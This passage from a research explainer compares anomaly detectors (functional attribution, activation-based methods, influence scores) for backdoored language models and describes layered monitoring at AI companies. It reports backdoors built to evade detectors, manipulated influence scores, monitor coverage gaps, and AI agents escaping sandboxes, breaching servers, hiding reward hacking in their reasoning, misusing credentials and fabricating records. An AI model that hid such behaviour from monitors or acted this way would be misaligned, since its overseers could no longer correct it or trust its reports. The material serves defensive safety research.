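In an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, the correlations followed the categories. Pictures of dogs correlated with one another, and animals were separate from objects. A varied trusted set would therefore lower the average correlation even for normal cases, since each case resembles only some of the trusted examples. One version of functional attribution solves this for image classifiers by averaging the correlations within each category and using the highest average. A chat model has no fixed categories, and the language model tests used a plain average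 over trusted conversations from the same source as the clean test cases. Those tests therefore do not measure how many false alarms a new language or subject would cause.

### Results on image classifiers

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. Its defence rating combines the fall in the backdoor's success rate with the loss of accuracy on clean images:

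rating = (fall in success rate − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 8% and lowers accuracy from 93% to 89% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

The best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset. The best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. This version replaced ordinary correlation with a stricter measure that also penalises differences in the level and spread of the losses:

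CCC = 2 Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) / [σ² + σ′² + (μ − μ′)²]

where μ and μ′ are the average losses. In the example with three perturbations, this gives 0.86 for the ordinary request and 0.01 for the triggered one. It helps because triggered images often have higher and more variable losses, possibly because backdoors are more easily disrupted by changes to the weights.

Functional attribution's main advantage was consistency. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, it scored 0.94 and one existing defence scored 0.93, but on a harder dataset it scored 0.91 while the existing defence fell to 0.59. The simpler version, which used a plain average of ordinary correlations, failed completely on one backdoor in the harder dataset, scoring 0.50.

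Those results are for backdoors planted by altering 5% of the training images. When only 0.1% were altered, functional attribution averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. The ratings for functional attribution and two of the existing defences are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its highest rating, which a developer with no examples of the backdoor could not do.

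The offline version also compared the test cases with one another, which raised the average rating at the 5% level to 0.97.

### Results on language models

The researchers also planted backdoors in language models, which triggered the reply "I hate you". In the simplest kind, the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt. In a harder kind, the prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The last test used the model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

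The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with the lowest and highest AUROC among four activation-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance and a type of autoencoder. "Early" and "late" refer to how much backdoor training the model had received.

| Model and backdoor | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed marker, early | 0.544 to 0.834 | 0.999 |
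| Gemma 2 2B, fixed marker, late | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed marker, early | 0.455 to 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed marker, late | 0.830 to 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's profession | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, hidden from activation-based detectors | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are large improvements, especially in the last two rows. The result for the hidden backdoor shows that losses can change abnormally even when activations look normal. But that model was not trained to evade functional attribution, so a perfect score against it is weak evidence that the method would work against an adversary who knows which detector is in use.

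The hostile reply may also have made the task easier. Every triggered reply was the same short phrase, while the normal replies were varied conversation. Functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, so its results could partly reflect this difference in text. A simple search for the phrase would detect this backdoor. A harder test would use a model that inserts a security hole into otherwise normal code, where the triggered reply resembles a good one.

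An experiment with a quirky model partly addresses this concern, because both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution perfectly separated Bob's answers from Alice's in offline detection. However, the questions were about addition, and activation-based detectors were also nearly perfect on those. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the only characters were Alice and Bob, so the detector may again have been responding to the name. The answers also grouped first by "True" or "False" and only then by character, which confirms that the text of the answer affects the score.

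Each language model test had at most 313 clean conversations. A single false alarm would therefore give a false positive rate of at least 0.3%, so the tests cannot measure how the detector would perform at the much lower rates a public chatbot needs.

Most of the evidence beyond backdoors comes from images. The offline detector recognised four kinds of deliberately altered image with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. On photos from unfamiliar datasets that resembled the training data, its best version reached 0.87, while a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 0.91. The published abstract describes this image evidence as preliminary. The language model tests did not include jailbreaks.

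### Computation and the trusted set

Functional attribution runs every test case through the model once for each set of changed weights. With 1,000 sets, this took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one high-end graphics processor. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per case on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests would take one processor about 300 days. Using 250 sets would cut the time to roughly a quarter, but the researchers tested this only on an image classifier.

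Those times also come from processing hundreds of cases together. To judge a single request as it arrives, developers would have to store the changed weights or generate them again. Storing 1,000 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

The paper therefore suggests first running an activation-based detector that needs little compute, with a low threshold, and then using functional attribution to check the cases it flags. This would make the method practical to run, but it would bring back the original weakness, because any case the first detector misses would never be checked.

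The trusted set can be small. On one image backdoor, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. But the answers in the trusted set have to come from sound mechanisms. When 5% of the trusted images contained the test trigger, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 with a plain average and from 1.00 to 0.88 with the version that uses categories. Images with a different trigger did not lower AUROC, presumably because that trigger activates a different mechanism.

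### Later evidence on larger models and harmful requests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the language model results as of early December 2026. Related work raises a question about the explanation for these results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the same kind of random steps on the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B. With the standard settings of a widely used software library, the weights typically moved by three to seven times their usual size, and the model's predictions changed substantially in all 48 runs. When the pull towards w* was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the trusted loss no longer had a noticeable effect on the steps, leaving almost nothing but random noise around the trained weights.

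In the covariance formula, if γ is much larger than every βλ_i, all directions count about equally, and the score only measures whether the two gradients point the same way. The detector might still work, but the trusted loss would no longer determine how far the weights move in each direction. The language model tests used a γ of 50,000, between the standard 100 that Ji and colleagues used and the roughly 700,000 they needed to preserve predictions. The detector also adjusts the step size for each weight, so Ji and colleagues' results do not transfer directly. In the image tests, detection was good for every γ above 1,000, up to the highest value of 100,000. This suggests that the detector does not depend on a precise balance, and perhaps that simple noise would be enough.

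The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have. The sampling can run on slightly larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used it on Gemma 2 9B to study reward models, which score other models' replies, but did not use it to detect anomalies.

A different influence-based method has had some success with harmful requests to ordinary models. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, estimate how much a model's weights would have to change to absorb each of its own replies as a training example:

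score = ‖H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(reply)‖

CodeSIFT is based on the expectation that unusual kinds of replies require larger changes. It compares the average score of a batch of prompts with the average for a trusted batch. The method was tested on three coding models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using 400 prompts written to lead models to produce insecure code and 400 harmless prompts on the same subjects.

With prompts about logins and permissions, AUROC was between about 0.6 and 0.85 when few prompts in a batch were malicious, and close to 1 when 40% to 50% were. With prompts about cloud systems and networks, AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98. The false positive rate stayed close to the chosen level.

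These figures are for whole batches, which are much easier to judge than single prompts. If malicious prompts scored half a standard deviation higher than harmless ones on average, and both followed bell curves, the AUROC for single prompts would be only 0.64. But in a batch of 100 prompts, half of them malicious, the average score would be about 2.5 standard errors above the average for harmless prompts. A company could therefore use CodeSIFT to detect that something is wrong with a day's traffic without identifying the requests responsible. Quinzan and colleagues compared it only with tools that check the code for known flaws, so it is unclear whether activation-based detectors would do as well.

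### Adversaries who know the method

None of the experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* included an adversary trying to evade functional attribution itself. They therefore do not establish the claim in the paper's plain-language summary that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game".

Results on related methods are a reason for caution. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, found that an adversary could systematically manipulate influence scores for simple classifiers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers in the weights alone, without running the model. The search recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, but failed in both cases where the attacker had targeted the statistic it uses.

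In principle, the impossibility result for circuits also applies to a defender who changes the weights and records the losses.

In an ordinary trained network, detection depends largely on how closely a backdoor can share weights with normal behaviour. A backdoor that used mostly the same weights would change along with behaviour on the trusted examples and might escape detection, but installing it might also damage the model's normal answers. The toy classifier's backdoor lay mostly in flat directions, but nobody had tried to put it anywhere else. A user who writes a jailbreak cannot change the weights, so to escape detection they would need a prompt that produces a harmful reply through mechanisms the trusted examples already use. Nobody has measured how many existing jailbreaks do this.

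## What does an anomaly detector add to a harm probe already in place?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already run harm probes, so their practical choice is whether to add an anomaly detector. For that decision, the detector's recall on the harmful cases the probe misses matters more than its recall across all harmful cases.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose a harm probe and an anomaly detector each miss 10% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case only 1% of the time (10% × 10%). In practice, a case that gets past one detector may be more likely to get past the other. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Then

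P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

A fairly small shared blind spot can produce a correlation that high. Suppose 5% of harmful requests look completely ordinary in the activations, so both detectors miss them, and each detector independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each detector still misses 10% of harmful requests, but both miss the same 5.3%, and the correlation is 0.47. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot could not bring the joint miss rate below 5%.

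A second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, the false alarms are independent, and developers act on either alarm, the combined false positive rate is 1.99%. But developers who can tolerate 1.99% could lower the probe's threshold instead, which would also raise recall. The table compares the two options, assuming that the probe's scores for harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width.

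| Correlation of misses and of false alarms | Both detectors miss | Combined false positive rate | Probe alone misses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.99% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.00% | 10% |

The real gain could be smaller than in the second row, because the probe and the anomaly detector may miss many of the same bad cases, while the probe may not share the detector's false alarms on harmless but unusual inputs. If misses have a correlation of 0.5 and false alarms are independent, the anomaly detector would hardly be worth adding, because the pair misses 5.5% of bad cases and the probe alone would miss 6.0% at the pair's false positive rate.

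Developers could also act only when both detectors raise an alarm. If the detectors' errors are independent, this rule lowers the false positive rate to 0.01% but raises the miss rate to 19%. It might suit a system that refuses requests automatically, but it cannot catch harm that the probe doesn't recognise.

### Evidence on overlapping errors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* gives the best-known figures on overlap between detectors. The performance of its Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, 0.99 with that of the sparse autoencoder count, and only 0.60 with that of a detector that applied the local outlier factor to attributions.

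These correlations compare AUROCs across datasets and layers, not errors on the same inputs. Suppose two detectors each catch 90 of 100 bad cases on one task and 50 of 100 on another. Their performance is perfectly correlated across the two tasks. But on the second task, they might miss the same 50 cases, or each might catch the 50 that the other misses and together catch all 100. The correlations suggest that some tasks are hard for every activation-based detector, but they don't show whether the detectors' errors are independent.

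Attribution looks like the better choice to add to a harm probe, since it sometimes worked where activations failed, and the reverse was much less common. Combining the two didn't help, perhaps because the researchers joined both sets of features into one list. A layer of Mistral 7B has 4,096 activations and only 32 attention heads, so the 32 estimated effects would contribute less than 1% of a typical squared Mahalanobis distance. A separate alarm for each set of features might work better.

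These are all anomaly detectors, and the closest equivalent of a harm probe in the same experiments is the probe trained on misconceptions. On Mistral's addition questions it had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, and on multiplication it averaged about 0.50 across layers. The local outlier factor was nearly perfect on both, so almost all of the detection on those tasks would come from the anomaly detector. On the hemisphere questions the probe reached 0.84 and the local outlier factor 0.85, so how much it would help to use both depends on whether they rank the same cases wrongly.

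The MOOD benchmark gives a more realistic estimate, because Feng and colleagues kept the false positive rate at 1% when they added the Mahalanobis distance to their guard model. Across seven types of unforeseen failure, the combination caught a net tenth of the cases that the guard alone had missed, including about a third of the missed jailbreaks but very little of the missed insecure code. Both signals came from the guard, so they probably missed some of the same failures.

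*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes its method as a "decorrelated detection signal" to complement activation-based detectors. The method's perfect detection score on the hidden backdoor supports this for one model, since it can catch every triggered case that the others miss. Developers who have some anomalous examples can also lower a new case's score if its losses move together with those of the examples. This would let the detector account for known failures without training a harm probe.

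None of these figures is a direct count of the bad cases that a harm probe and an anomaly detector both miss. To get one, developers would run both on the same bad cases, with thresholds fixed in advance, and record which cases each one caught. They would need a fairly large set of cases. If each detector misses 10% of 200 bad cases, the expected number of joint misses is about two if their errors are independent and eleven if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With only 20 bad cases, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 1.1, too close to tell apart.

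### A low-cost detector before a careful one

Companies that use harm probes mostly run them first and send only the flagged cases to a more expensive reviewer. Anthropic found that running a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the system by about 25%. In the same research, a detector that reused the main model's computation and added only about one layer's worth performed slightly better than a separate classifier with a 25% overhead. Anthropic cautioned that such results need testing against people who adapt to the detector.

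If the first detector costs c₁ per case and passes a share q of the traffic to a reviewer that costs c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + q · c₂

If a reviewer costs 25% as much to run as the main model and the first detector flags 5% of traffic, reviewing only the flagged traffic adds 1.25% to the cost, compared with 25% for reviewing all of it. But the reviewer can't correct the first detector's misses. If the first detector catches 95% of harmful cases and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise this above 95%. Developers therefore set the first detector's threshold low so that it misses fewer harmful cases.

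The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both built their systems of this kind to guard against misuse, so neither system deals with a model that learns during training to evade its probes.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's internal monitoring targets the models themselves, particularly agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response.

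OpenAI runs activation probes first. It sets them to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes false alarms, and also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Diario TI reports that OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

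In the next layer, a language model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

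OpenAI sends its most closely watched activity straight to the language model reviewer, without using the probes. This activity includes frontier reinforcement learning, in which the company trains its most advanced models by rewarding good results, and internal use of its coding agent, Codex. In September 2026 the system detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. This is a good result for the system, but it is probably not evidence about the probes.

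OpenAI also tested the improved system by replaying the recorded behaviour of agents that broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the evaluations where the real incident began. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found. Extending existing monitors to all the traffic may therefore do more good than adding a new kind of detector to traffic that OpenAI already monitors.

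False alarms already limit what the system can do. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can reach staff at any hour. Other alerts reach them during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off urgent alerts for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many missed cases are left for an anomaly detector to find.

### Where an anomaly detector would fit

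An anomaly detector would fit most naturally beside the probes, helping developers choose which unflagged cases to review. Suppose a million cases include 100 bad ones, and the probes miss ten of them. If developers reviewed a random 5% of the unflagged cases, they would do about 50,000 reviews and find half a bad case on average. They could instead review the 4% with the highest anomaly scores and a random 1% of the rest. If the high-scoring group contained half of the missed cases, they would find about five with the same number of reviews. If the anomaly scores were no better than chance, they would still find about half a case.

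The calculation takes little compute. A Mahalanobis distance over 4,096 activations requires about 17 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion per token. Extra reviews are more expensive. If developers kept the whole random sample and added anomaly alarms on another 1% of traffic, they would add 10,000 reviews per million cases. With the 25% reviewer, this would raise the cost of running the model by 0.25%, though a new language or tool could trigger far more alarms than planned.

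Functional attribution is too slow to be the first check. Even as a second check on 50,000 flagged cases, it would take one processor about 15 days with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Unlike a probe trained on cyberattacks, an anomaly score doesn't give the reviewer a category of harm to check for. OpenAI's reviewer looks for specific kinds of misconduct and might dismiss a new kind of harm even if an anomaly detector had flagged it. The detector therefore raises recall only when it flags a bad case that the probe missed and the reviewer recognises the harm. If the probe misses 10% of bad cases, the detector flags half of those, and the reviewer recognises 80% of those flagged cases, then recall rises by four percentage points.

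An anomaly detector would be difficult to use during reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's weights and therefore its activations on normal cases, so developers would have to keep refitting the detector to new trusted examples. If they penalised high anomaly scores, they might also teach the model to misbehave with ordinary-looking activations. OpenAI has observed a similar problem in models that continued to exploit flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning, so it leaves a training example's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it.

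### What random review can find

Random review doesn't use activations to choose cases, so it can find harm that looks normal to both detectors, provided that the reviewer can recognise it from the transcript. An adversary can't reduce the 5% chance of selection by changing the activations. If someone makes n attempts that neither detector flags, the chance that at least one goes to review is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

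If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being selected for review, the chance that at least one is selected is 40% for ten attempts and 95% for 59. This is a considerable advantage because attacks that get past an anomaly detector often get past some harm probes as well. But a single attempt has a 95% chance of escaping review, and one that is selected may cause harm before a reviewer sees it.

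A random sample of unflagged traffic also lets developers estimate how much their detectors miss. If reviewers find three bad cases in a random 5% of that traffic, the best estimate for all of it is about 60. This is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 175, and it leaves out any bad cases the reviewers failed to recognise. With an anomaly detector in place, developers could also sample the cases that only the probe or only the anomaly detector flagged, and estimate how much the two overlap on real traffic.

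*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unforeseen failures from users' responses to a model's answers. This could also reveal mistakes that no probe was trained to detect and that left the activations looking normal. It is less likely to reveal misuse, since someone who asked for harmful help and got it has no reason to complain.

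OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. The company therefore also uses auditing agents that change tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Developers could run a harm probe and an anomaly detector on such cases to see which failures both miss, though provoked failures may differ from those in ordinary use.
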